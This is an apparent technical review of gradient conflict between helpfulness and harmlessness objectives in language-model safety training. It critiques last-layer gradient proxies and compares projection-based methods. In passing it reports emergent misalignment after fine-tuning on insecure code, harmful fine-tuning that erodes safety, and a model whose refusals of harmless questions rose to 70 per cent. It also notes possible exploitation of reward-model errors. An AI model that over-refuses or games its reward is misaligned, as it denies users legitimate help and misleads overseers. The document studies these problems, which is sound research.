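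Gradients with respect to the activations, Z, would be useless for most safety studies. Sener and Koltun's tasks all use the same images, so every task has a gradient at the same activations. But if the safety loss uses harmful prompts and the utility loss uses ordinary questions, neither loss depends on the activations for the other's prompts. The two gradients at Z are then at right angles by construction, even if the two losses push every weight in opposite directions.

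### A safety study based on one matrix

Fine-tuning a chat model on code with security flaws can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) argues that such training erodes the model's earlier alignment. Part of its evidence is a comparison of gradients in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on two sets of 400 examples. The answers in both sets contain the same insecure code, but in one set the user explains that the flaws are for a legitimate purpose, such as testing a security scanner.

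Giordani computed each example's gradient on a single matrix, the output projection of the final attention layer. It has 26.2 million weights, less than a thousandth of the model. The obvious reason for this restriction is storage. At 16 bits per number, 800 gradients take up 42 gigabytes for this matrix and would take up about 51 terabytes for the whole model.

The cosines were often positive within each set and often near zero or negative between the sets. Giordani concludes that the two framings produce different and potentially opposing learning signals. But the cosines were computed after subtracting the overall mean gradient, which pushes the two groups apart whatever the data. If the average gradients of the groups are (10, 1) and (10, −1), their cosine is +0.98, and a small step on either group lowers both losses. Subtracting the overall mean leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a cosine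 of −1. The centred cosines can therefore show that the groups differ, but the raw cosines are needed to tell whether they conflict.

Giordani calls the gradient evidence circumstantial and warns that structural differences between the datasets could explain it. The choice of matrix is also a problem, because in the same paper's analysis of activations, the model trained on insecure code starts to diverge from the aligned model at around layer 30, long before the final attention layer. Comparing gradients around that layer would have been more relevant to the argument.

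### How the last layer's cosine arises

In a language model, the last layer is the output matrix W, and its input is the final hidden state h. Let p be the list of predicted probabilities and y the target, a list with 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The slope of the usual next-token loss at the output is the prediction error e = p − y, so the gradient on W is ehᵀ, and the single-layer formula from the discussion of multitask learning becomes

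$$\cos(g_1, g_2) = \cos(e_1, e_2)\,\cos(h_1, h_2)$$

For a matrix in an earlier layer, both factors change:

$$\cos\big(g_1^{(l)}, g_2^{(l)}\big) = \cos\big(J_1^{\top} e_1,\, J_2^{\top} e_2\big)\,\cos\big(x_1^{(l)}, x_2^{(l)}\big)$$

Here x⁽ˡ⁾ is the input to that matrix, and J describes how small changes in the matrix's output change the token scores. J generally differs between prompts. In a transformer, attention also carries the error back to earlier tokens, so the full gradient is a sum of such products. Neither factor of the last-layer gradient determines the corresponding factor in earlier layers.

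The proxy is perfect when both objectives use the same prompt and only two next tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. If the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.7, the error is (−0.3, 0.3) when the target is the refusal and (0.7, −0.7) when the target is the answer. These errors point in opposite directions, as they would at any other probability. Since the prompt is the same, so are h, J and every layer's input. The cosine is therefore −1 in all layers, as it was for the reward model that scores one pair of answers in two ways. With two possible tokens, any difference between layers must come from using different prompts.

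Real vocabularies are larger, which weakens the result when probability is spread evenly. If M tokens are equally likely, the errors for two different targets have a cosine of −1/(M − 1), which is −0.5 for three tokens and almost zero for 50,000. In practice, a few tokens usually hold most of the probability. If a refusal word and a compliant word have 45 per cent each and the rest is spread thinly over the vocabulary, the cosine is about −0.98.

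With a larger vocabulary, gradients from a single prompt can also conflict in one layer and agree in another. Suppose the candidates are "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "Sure", with rows (1, 0.2, 0), (1, −0.2, 0) and (−2, 0, 0) in the output matrix, and the final hidden state is (0, 0, 1). All three words score 0, so they are equally likely. One training example has the target "Sorry" and another has "Unfortunately". Their gradients in the output matrix have a cosine of −0.5. The layers below receive Wᵀe, which is (−1, −0.2, 0) for the first target and (−1, 0.2, 0) for the second, with a cosine of +0.92. The gradients conflict in the output matrix because the target words differ, but both examples push the rest of the network towards refusal.

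Computing gradients over whole answers adds the opposite distortion. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) examines why preferred and rejected answers often become more or less likely together during preference training. It shows that the inner product between the gradients of two answers grows as the answers share more tokens. This product can be large and positive for the whole answers while it is small and negative for individual tokens. A cosine between full-answer gradients may therefore reflect the answers' shared wording more than the few tokens that make one a refusal.

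### Two networks in which the proxy fails

The effect of different prompts is easiest to see in a network with two layers and two possible tokens. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A, and the output matrix is the identity, so it passes errors back unchanged. Two prompts have opposite targets, so the cosine between their errors is −1 in both layers, and only the similarity of the inputs can vary.

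| Inputs | A | Last-layer cosine | First-layer cosine | Whole-network cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | diag(1, 0.1) | −0.98 | 0 | −0.33 |
| (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) | diag(0.1, 1) | 0 | −0.98 | −0.96 |

In the first network, the inputs are at right angles, so the gradients don't conflict in the first layer. A then shrinks the second number of each input to a tenth, giving the hidden states (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). These are nearly parallel, and the gradients conflict almost completely in the last layer. The cosine between the last-layer gradients is three times as negative as the cosine for the whole network.

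In the second network, the inputs are nearly parallel, and A maps them to the orthogonal vectors (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1), so the last-layer gradients show no conflict. The whole-network cosine is still close to −1 because it is a weighted average over layers, and the first layer's much larger gradients give it most of the weight.

The second network is more worrying for safety research. A harmless request and a dangerous one that resembles it, such as killing a process and killing a person, start with similar representations, which a well-trained model separates in later layers. If their final hidden states are far apart, the last-layer cosine could be near zero even though the conflict that causes over-refusal is present in earlier layers, where the representations are still similar.

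*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, uses a related proxy. It sums the gradient with respect to the final hidden state over the tokens of each answer and compares the angles between these sums. The paper's justification is that, by the chain rule, the updates in every layer factor through this gradient. That is true for a single token, but the other factor, how the hidden state depends on the layer's weights, varies across tokens and prompts. For both networks in the table, the proxy would give −1, which is badly wrong for the first layer of the first network and the last layer of the second.

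### How much of the error reaches earlier layers

The output matrix of a real model is far from the identity. It has tens of thousands of rows, one for each token, but the hidden state has only a few thousand dimensions, so backpropagation through the matrix loses much of the error. The same mismatch rules out the near-orthogonal matrix that *InfCLIP* relies on. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, measured the loss in five model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen3. Between 95 and 99 per cent of the error's norm lay in directions that the output matrix doesn't pass back. The cosine between the full error and the part that remained was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3.

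The two figures are consistent, but the first is easy to misread. The lost and remaining parts are at right angles, so their squared norms add up to the total squared norm. If the lost part has 95 per cent of the norm, the remaining part has √(1 − 0.95²), or 31 per cent. If the lost part has 99 per cent, the remaining part has 14 per cent. Earlier layers therefore receive between 2 and 10 per cent of the error, measured by squared norm.

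Godey and Artzi argue that this compression makes training much less efficient. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, agrees that the compression occurs but disputes that it is harmful. The part of the gradient lost in compression still trains the output matrix, and deleting it from that matrix's updates raised the loss of a small model from 2.26 to 2.89. Murugan also found that much of the damage Godey and Artzi attribute to a narrower backward path may come from their method of narrowing it, which also restricts the model's predictions. In a 2.3-million-parameter model, halving the rank of the backward signal alone raised the loss by 0.06, compared with 0.18 for halving the rank of the output matrix itself.

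Both accounts undermine the last-layer gradient as a proxy, whichever is right about efficiency. The cosine between two objectives' gradients on the output matrix depends on the whole error, but at least 90 per cent of that error, by squared norm, affects no other layer. The objectives could therefore conflict in that part and agree in the part that reaches the other layers, or the reverse.

### Tests of layer choice in influence estimation

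Influence estimation offers an independent test of last-layer gradients. It estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's answer on a test example. One common method, TracIn, takes the inner product of the two examples' gradients and sums it over several stages of training. The same inner product defines gradient conflict. If it is negative, the training example should have made the test answer worse. Researchers can check this by deleting such examples and retraining, but nobody has done so for per-layer conflict scores.

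In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) applied TracIn to each layer of a small network that sorts news articles. They removed the training examples that seemed to help a test answer most, retrained the network, and recorded the change in its score for the correct class. They then repeated this with the examples that seemed to hurt most. If the estimates are good, the score should fall after the first removal and rise after the second.

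| Gradients from | Average cosine between examples | Change without "helpful" examples | Change without "harmful" examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer (word embeddings) | 0.035 | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Second layer | 0.075 | −0.075 | +0.022 |
| Third layer | 0.21 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| Last layer | 0.23 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All layers | | −0.065 | +0.046 |

Last-layer gradients performed badly, and their estimates for harmful examples had the wrong sign. Using gradients from all layers worked about as well as using those from the first layer. In a small BERT model trained to recognise toxic comments, removing the examples rated helpful changed the score by −0.100 when the ratings came from word-embedding gradients, but by only −0.013 when they came from last-layer gradients.

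Yeh and colleagues attribute this to the rising cosines. Later layers process different examples in similar ways, so many examples have large influences that cancel out, and the scores no longer distinguish between them. The cosine formula suggests the same thing, since similar hidden states make the last layer's cosines larger in magnitude, whether positive or negative. But part of the rise has a simpler cause. In the first layer, an example has a gradient only on the embeddings of the words it contains, so two texts with no words in common have a cosine of zero there, whatever they mean.

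Vitel and Chhabra (2025) replied in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, testing four larger models on eight language tasks. They added wrong labels to the training data, removed the 30 per cent of examples with the lowest influence, and retrained. The amount of cancellation in a layer had little or no correlation with accuracy after retraining. They agree that the last layer is usually the worst choice for computing influence, but in the larger models the best was generally an early or middle group of attention layers. In Mistral 7B, the best layers beat the worst by 10 to 15 per cent. The exception was Llama 3.2 1B, where no layer's scores did better than removing examples at random.

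Two of their other results are relevant to conflict. Influence scores from early, middle and late layers correlated only weakly with one another, so a last-layer ranking is a poor predictor of a middle-layer one. TracIn on Mistral's last layer also rose from 12th place to joint first when they stopped averaging scores over test examples, the usual method, and instead counted votes for the most harmful training examples based on each test example's scores. The last-layer gradients did contain the relevant information, but a few large values had apparently dominated the average. A few large values could also dominate the cosine between two batch gradients.

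None of these results transfers directly to chat models. The last layer in these experiments is mostly a classifier with a few possible outputs, and Yeh and colleagues caution that their finding may not hold for models that generate text. Vitel and Chhabra, however, report that their results hold on generative datasets.

### Evidence from safety training

No published work seems to compare last-layer and whole-network conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned chat models on harmless instructions to find which examples weaken safety. For each example, they computed the cosine between its gradient and the reversion direction, which points from the aligned model's weights back to the pretrained model's. Because cosines over billions of weights are close to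 zero, they used only the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most.

For the examples with the largest gradients in Qwen2.5 7B, the cosine was 0.28 in the output projection of the last attention layer, 0.12 in that layer's value matrix, and practically zero in the middle layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.10 in the last MLP, −0.03 in the last value matrix, and −0.02 in the middle layers. So a last-layer measurement would have misrepresented the middle layers, and in Llama its sign would have depended on which matrix was measured.

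It is also uncertain what the sign means. Bach and colleagues take a positive cosine to mean that training on an example partly reverses alignment. But training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, so unless they flipped the sign first, a positive cosine means a step away from the pretrained weights. They call this analysis preliminary.

Other measurements are harder to compare. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* reports a single cosine between the gradients of a user's task and of safety alignment, which fell from 0.02 with clean user data to −0.16 at the highest share of harmful examples. A last-layer cosine from the same batches would have tested the proxy directly. Cai and colleagues found generally lower conflict scores in the final layers, which hints that the proxy might understate the conflict, but their scores cover only attention heads and combine opposition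 with sensitivity.

### A check that developers can run

A comparison of helpfulness with harmlessness can use every layer, because it needs only one average gradient for each objective. This takes two backward passes and enough memory to keep the first gradient while computing the second. The usual reason for using only the last layer is the memory needed to store a separate gradient for every example. Even per-example comparisons can cover every layer if one reduces each layer's gradient to a few numbers. *Grad Detect* (2026), a method for detecting false statements by language models, does this by computing the cosine between an example's gradient and a set of reference gradients in every layer.

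A developer can therefore test the last-layer proxy before using it. They record the inner product of the two gradients and both norms for every weight matrix, which is enough to calculate the cosine for any layer and for the whole network. Repeating this on about 20 pairs of batches, at several stages of training, shows whether the last-layer and whole-network cosines have the same sign and rise and fall together. If they do, the last layer is a reasonable stand-in for that model and those data, although it still can't show which of the other layers conflict.

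The batches should include some prompts that each have both a helpful and a harmless target answer, so that the inputs match at least up to the first word of the answer. If the last-layer cosine is strongly negative on these prompts but near zero between separate sets of harmful and ordinary prompts, the difference in prompts is probably hiding the conflict in the separate sets. A few large values can dominate the average cosine, so the number of batch pairs with a negative cosine should be counted too.

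A conflict between gradients in the output matrix has no effect if training leaves that matrix frozen, as LoRA fine-tuning often does. Some smaller models use the same matrix for the output and the word embeddings, so its gradient combines contributions from both the last layer and the first.

The most direct test is to move the weights a small step against the helpfulness gradient and measure how the harmlessness loss changes on new prompts, once changing only the last layer and once changing all the trainable weights. If the loss falls in one case and rises in the other, the last-layer proxy has the wrong sign.

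## Does acting on the conflict where it is found remove the trade-off?

If the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is located in a few parts of a network, a method that acts on those parts should beat one that treats all weights alike. The comparison is fair only if both methods change the same number of weights and train on the same data for the same length of time. In such a test, the quarter of heads that CAST chose did only slightly better than a random quarter. Most other methods correct the gradient over all the trainable weights or keep it out of a subspace, rather than choosing which parts of the network to act on. If they work, they may show that conflicting gradients do damage, but they wouldn't show which layers are affected.

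A better update rule can avoid needless losses while both objectives can still improve, but no update rule can remove a trade-off that comes from the objectives themselves.

### One pair of gradients under six rules

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) protects a chat model's safety while a user fine-tunes it for another task. If the user's gradient and the safety gradient have a negative inner product, it applies PCGrad's projection to the user's gradient only, then adds the safety gradient.

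*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes GAPO, which builds on MGDA, a method that uses the smallest-norm average of the gradients. Before taking that average, GAPO divides each gradient by the p-th power of its own norm, with p equal to 1 or 2.

RACO, from *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, starts with the weighted sum g₀ of the gradients, using weights that the user sets, and adds a correction:

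$$g = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{G}{\|G\|}$$

G mixes the same gradients, favouring whichever objective would otherwise gain least, and c sets the size of the correction. RACO also clips the weights in this mixture so that no objective gets more weight in G than the user gave it.

OGPSA, from *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, computes gradients on a few small sets of ordinary tasks. The columns of a matrix U form an orthonormal basis for the directions these gradients span, and OGPSA removes that part from the safety gradient:

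$$\tilde g_{\text{safe}} = g_{\text{safe}} - U U^{\top} g_{\text{safe}}$$

Suppose the capability gradient has norm 3, the safety gradient has norm 1, and the cosine between them is −0.5. The two objectives have equal weights, and RACO uses c = 0.4. The table shows how much a small step of length α lowers each loss, in multiples of α.

| Rule | Capability loss falls by | Safety loss falls by |
|---|---|---|
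| Plain sum | 2.83 | −0.19 |
| RACO | 2.22 | 0.21 |
| SafeGrad | 1.89 | 0.36 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| MGDA | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| OGPSA | 0 | 0.87 |

The plain sum follows the larger gradient and makes the model less safe. The other five rules avoid that. They differ mainly in how they divide progress between the two losses, and the more a rule lowers the safety loss, the less it lowers the capability loss. None of them uses information about layers.

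### Projection during harmful fine-tuning

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B with LoRA on 1,000 examples of a user's task, some of which they replaced with harmful questions and answers. In the next table, the task was to tell positive from negative film reviews, and 20 per cent of the data was harmful. A separate model judged how many answers to 1,000 risky prompts were unsafe.

| Training | Unsafe answers | Task accuracy |
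|---|---|---|
| User's data only | 54.1% | 94.4% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 32.7% | 93.8% |
| SafeGrad with refusals as targets | 11.7% | 93.7% |
| SafeGrad with KL loss | 4.4% | 93.5% |

SafeGrad protected the model with almost no loss in task performance. Averaged over several proportions of harmful data, accuracy on GSM8K was 66.2 per cent with SafeGrad and 60.0 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning.

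It is unclear how much of this comes from the projection. When 100 safety examples are mixed into the user's data, the model trains on each one about ten times in ten passes. SafeGrad draws a safety batch at each of its 1,000 steps, so if those batches are as large as the user's, the model trains on each example about 100 times. The right comparison would be a plain sum of the two gradients, with the same safety batches and no projection. With 25 per cent harmful data, the cosine between the two gradients was −0.05, so a plain sum still lowers the safety loss unless the user's gradient is more than 20 times as long as the safety gradient.

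The safety gradient may well be that short with the KL loss. KL divergence measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the original model, here on the safety prompts. Before fine-tuning the two models are identical, so the loss is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Near that minimum the loss is about ½dᵀFd, where d is the displacement of the weights and F is a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. After one step on the user's task, d = −αg_user, and the gradient of the KL loss is Fd. Its inner product with the user's gradient is then

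$$g_{\text{user}} \cdot F d = -\alpha\, g_{\text{user}}^{\top} F\, g_{\text{user}} \le 0$$

Further training on the same task therefore conflicts with the KL loss whenever the task changes the model's answers to safety prompts at all, as fine-tuning on poetry could. A negative cosine against this loss is a sign of drift, which may or may not be harmful. As noted earlier, the cosine was close to zero on clean data, so either the effect was small or Yi and colleagues measured the cosine with refusals as targets.

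That near-zero cosine also limits what SafeGrad can show about helpfulness, because the user's harmless task hardly conflicted with safety. The conflict came from the harmful examples, and SafeGrad filters out much of what they teach. SafeGrad was never tested on a legitimate task that conflicts strongly with safety.

### Balancing two rewards

GAPO does address helpfulness and harmlessness directly. Its designers trained Mistral 7B with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, on a helpfulness reward and a harmlessness reward. These are the scores on test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF.

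| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness reward only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness reward only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 |

On these prompts, GAPO improved both scores, but neither came close to the score achieved by training on that reward alone, so much of the trade-off remained. On ordinary helpfulness prompts from HH-RLHF, however, GAPO with p = 1 scored 12.56, higher than the 9.44 of the model trained only on helpfulness. Any conflict therefore seems to depend heavily on the prompts. But the same reward models provided both the training signal and the test scores, so some of the gains may come from exploiting the reward models' errors.

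With two objectives and p = 1, GAPO scales both gradients to length 1 and then takes their shortest weighted average. For two vectors of equal length, that average gives each a weight of one half, whatever the angle between them. GAPO therefore equalizes the sizes of the gradients but does not adjust for their conflict. It still did better overall than MGDA, which takes the angle into account. This agrees with the multitask studies in which gradient size mattered at least as much as direction.

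It also makes GAPO's last-layer proxy less worrying. To save memory, Li and colleagues compute the gradients on the last layer only. When p = 1, an error in the angle between the two gradients does no harm, but an error in the ratio of their norms would still bias the whole update towards one objective.

RACO has a cleaner comparison because one of its baselines is the same training with a plain weighted sum of the gradients. For summaries of Reddit posts, the objectives were quality and brevity, and in 60 per cent of the pairs the better summary was longer. With 80/20 weights, the weighted sum generally improved the favoured objective at the other's expense, while RACO improved both. RACO also reached better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness scores in versions of Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B.

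The direct comparisons between answers are less impressive. GPT-5.1 judged RACO's answers against those of two baselines, with instructions to put harmlessness first. RACO won 79 per cent of the time in one comparison but only 43 per cent in another. All the win rates are consistent with a test of 83 prompts, counting ties as half a win. With so few prompts, a win rate within about 11 points of 50 per cent could easily be chance, and most of the results are in that range. RACO's designers also chose a different c for different models, from 0.4 to 0.8.

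Under the assumptions of RACO's convergence theorem, any point at which RACO settles is a critical point of the weighted loss. Ordinary weighted training searches for critical points of the same loss. RACO can therefore reach one faster or end at a different one, but every solution available to it is also available to ordinary weighted training.

### Keeping safety training away from general ability

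OGPSA and a related method start from the model's existing general ability and restrict only the safety update. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* tested OGPSA on 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. StrongReject measures resistance to disguised harmful requests, and IFEval measures how well a model follows precise instructions.

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B StrongReject | Qwen2.5 7B IFEval | Llama 3.1 8B StrongReject | Llama 3.1 8B IFEval |
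|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 64.3 | 56.6 | 67.3 |
| Ordinary safety training | 95.5 | 51.9 | 99.9 | 43.3 |
| Weights averaged with the original | 73.4 | 60.4 | 83.3 | 62.1 |
| General data mixed in | 73.2 | 56.9 | 75.7 | 59.2 |
| OGPSA | 97.1 | 64.0 | 94.5 | 57.7 |

In Qwen, OGPSA removed the trade-off between these two tests almost completely. In Llama, it recovered only 60 per cent of the lost instruction-following and lost some safety. Even simple averaging of the weights eased the trade-off in Qwen, keeping 56 per cent of the gain on StrongReject with 31 per cent of the loss on IFEval. The averaging treated every layer alike, so we can't tell from it whether some layers would have gained more than others.

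The paper's headline figure is an "average gain" over ten tests, which OGPSA raises from 33.98 to 42.74 per cent in Qwen and from 19.74 to 32.98 per cent in Llama. This figure is the mean of the relative changes, so it gives enormous weight to tests with low starting scores. The extreme case is SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, on which Qwen scored 3.33 per cent before safety training, 0.53 after ordinary training and 3.03 with OGPSA. The 2.5-point difference between the two methods accounts for 86 per cent of the improvement in Qwen's average. In Llama, SimpleQA accounts for more than the whole improvement, and OGPSA's average gain over the other nine tests is lower than that of ordinary training.

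OGPSA includes a test of location, where location means a subspace. In supervised fine-tuning of Qwen, the researchers changed only which ordinary data supplied the protected directions.

| Protected directions from | SimpleQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.79 | 57.3 |
| Helpfulness data | 1.16 | 58.0 |
| Truthfulness data | 3.70 | 62.9 |
| Both | 3.61 | 63.0 |
| GSM8K mathematics problems | 3.44 | 60.6 |

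Removing one random direction out of billions would change almost nothing, so the first row also serves as a random control. The choice of direction clearly matters. But school mathematics data protected factual recall almost as well as truthfulness data did, while general helpfulness data hardly protected it. This is hard to reconcile with a separate region for each skill. Perhaps mathematics and factual recall both depend on a tendency to commit to an answer, which refusal training weakens, though the experiment can't confirm this.

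*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes the second method, null-space constrained policy optimization (NSPO), which works on the inputs of each weight matrix. The researchers run the model on 1,000 ordinary problems, record the input vectors, and find the directions in which those vectors have almost no energy. They then multiply every safety gradient on the right by a projection P that keeps only these directions. For a single token, the gradient δhᵀ becomes δ(Ph)ᵀ.

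Suppose that ordinary prompts produce only inputs along (1, 0), and a harmful request produces (3, 1). The projection reduces the harmful input to (0, 1). An update built from it leaves the matrix's output on ordinary prompts unchanged, however large the step. It still changes the output on the harmful request, but only a tenth as much as the full gradient would, because the inner product with (3, 1) is 1 instead of 10. The guarantee is therefore stronger than OGPSA's, which holds only for small steps, but learning is slower wherever harmful and ordinary requests produce similar inputs to the layer. If the optimizer is Adam, its rescaling can also alter the step so that it changes the output on ordinary prompts.

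NSPO reduced Qwen2.5 7B's harmful answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 13.8 to 0.5 per cent. The model's GSM8K accuracy went from 81.7 to 82.0, and its MMLU score stayed at 71.7. Llama 3 8B lost three points on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, and little on other tests. The same reinforcement learning without projection made the models safe but much less capable. Replacing the projection with a KL penalty kept them capable but made them less safe.

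These results fit the idea that interference with ordinary inputs causes most of the alignment tax in this setting. They don't show which layers the interference occurs in, because Niu and colleagues' ablations vary the data, the number of samples and the energy threshold but not the layers. Projection also isn't the only way to avoid the tax. BFPO, which combines helpfulness and harmlessness in one preference loss and trains on mixed data, beat NSPO in ten of 14 comparisons of general ability. But it was much less safe on HarmBench, where Qwen trained with BFPO gave harmful answers 11.3 per cent of the time.

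The trade-off also reappears in NSPO's settings. Recording more ordinary samples, or lowering the threshold so that P excludes more directions, preserved more ability but made the model less safe. If harmful requests used directions that ordinary prompts never use, a stricter projection would not reduce safety. The loss of safety is consistent with the overlap that Ponkshe and colleagues found in both weights and activations.

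These evaluations do not measure over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests that look dangerous. NSPO's seven tests of general ability contain no such requests, and *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* used only the unsafe half of XSTest. SafeGrad's evaluation covers only task accuracy and unsafe answers. A harmless question about killing a computer process resembles a harmful request more than a mathematics problem, so protecting the model's behavior on ordinary inputs may do little to stop it from refusing the question.

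### How strongly the two preferences oppose each other

The conflict may be milder than the effort spent on resolving it suggests. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, trained four copies of a model with DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF. One learned to prefer the more helpful answers, one the less helpful, one the more harmless and one the less harmless. Subtracting the second model's weights from the first's gives a helpfulness vector:

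$$\phi_{\text{help}} = \theta_{\text{help}+} - \theta_{\text{help}-}$$

The other two models give a harmlessness vector in the same way. The subtraction is a good design because it cancels any change that training on this dataset causes regardless of the labels.

The cosine between the two vectors was 0.38 in Llama 3.2 3B, 0.40 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.34 in Mistral 7B. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the objectives are partly aligned. Adding both vectors to Llama 3.2 3B raised its helpfulness score from 0.25 to 1.39 and its harmlessness score from −2.27 to 3.59. However, mild trade-offs appeared when Liang and colleagues varied the strength of each vector in finer steps.

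A positive cosine here is compatible with the negative ones that other studies found. Both vectors come from the same pairs of answers, and in many pairs the same answer is presumably labelled both more helpful and more harmless. Suppose each pair changes the weights by the same amount, at right angles to the other pairs' changes, with a sign that depends on the label. If the two labels agree on a share a of the pairs, the cosine between the vectors is 2a − 1. Agreement on 70 per cent of pairs would therefore give a positive cosine of 0.4, even though the two labels would change the weights in opposite directions on the other 30 per cent.

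The stage of training matters too. Liang and colleagues started from models with instruction training but no preference training, which could still improve a lot on both objectives. Gradients can agree at that stage and conflict later, as in the earlier example with a single weight. Cai and colleagues used chat models that already had safety training, with MMLU questions as a stand-in for helpfulness.

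One of Liang and colleagues' variations shows how the usual scores can miss a trade-off. They rebuilt the vectors using PPO instead of DPO. In Llama 3.1 8B, helpfulness rose from 2.00 to 2.47 and harmlessness from 3.25 to 5.93, but the model's refusal rate on 817 harmless factual questions also rose, from 10 to 70 per cent. The helpfulness scores came from a reward model, which evidently didn't penalize refusals enough.

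### Whether the conflict stays in one place

Any method that measures the conflict once and then acts on it relies on the conflict staying in the same place. Yi and colleagues tracked the whole-network cosine while fine-tuning with 25 per cent harmful data, and it stayed negative throughout. But the whole-network cosine can stay negative however much the conflict moves between layers.

OGPSA's refresh rate is more informative. OGPSA recomputes the protected directions every few steps. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* varied that interval during DPO in Qwen, but the run lasted only about 78 steps.

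| Directions recomputed | StrongReject | SimpleQA | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 63.6 | 1.57 | 63.2 | 73.4 |
| Never | 65.1 | 1.50 | 60.8 | 74.9 |
| Every 10 steps | 65.0 | 2.91 | 61.9 | 72.9 |
| Every 5 steps | 72.6 | 3.35 | 63.4 | 72.8 |
| Every 2 steps | 80.6 | 3.49 | 59.9 | 72.4 |

Directions from the start of training did not protect SimpleQA performance. The paper attributes this to the directions becoming outdated as the weights change. If so, a description of where the conflict lies could be out of date within a few dozen training steps.

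Noise is another possible explanation. The method estimates each direction from a small batch and draws a new batch at every refresh, so frequent refreshing also averages over more examples. A fixed direction may fail because it describes only one batch. Computing the fixed directions from all the reference data would separate the two explanations. The MMLU score adds to the doubt because it was highest when the directions never changed. The StrongReject score rose by 17 points with the most frequent refreshing, even though, to first order, projection can only slow down safety training. Something other than the removal of conflict must be contributing, possibly the optimizer's rescaling of the projected gradient.

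The random seed can also matter. Liang and colleagues' DPO vectors were almost identical across three seeds, with cosines of about 0.98 or higher. With PPO in Llama 3.1 8B, helpfulness vectors from different seeds had an average cosine of only 0.26, and harmlessness vectors 0.21. PPO vectors for the same objective were therefore less similar to each other than the DPO vectors for helpfulness and harmlessness were. A direction found in one PPO run may be of little use in another.

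NSPO, by contrast, computes its projection once, before training, and still preserves general ability. This may be because it measures each layer's inputs on ordinary prompts rather than gradients. If no update changes the first layer's output on those prompts, the second layer keeps receiving the same inputs, and so on up the network. The protected input directions therefore stay valid as long as the projection holds. Gradients also depend on the weights, so they change during training even when the outputs on ordinary prompts do not. If this explanation is right, a developer could measure the inputs once but would have to repeat a map of gradient conflict, such as CAST's, as training goes on.
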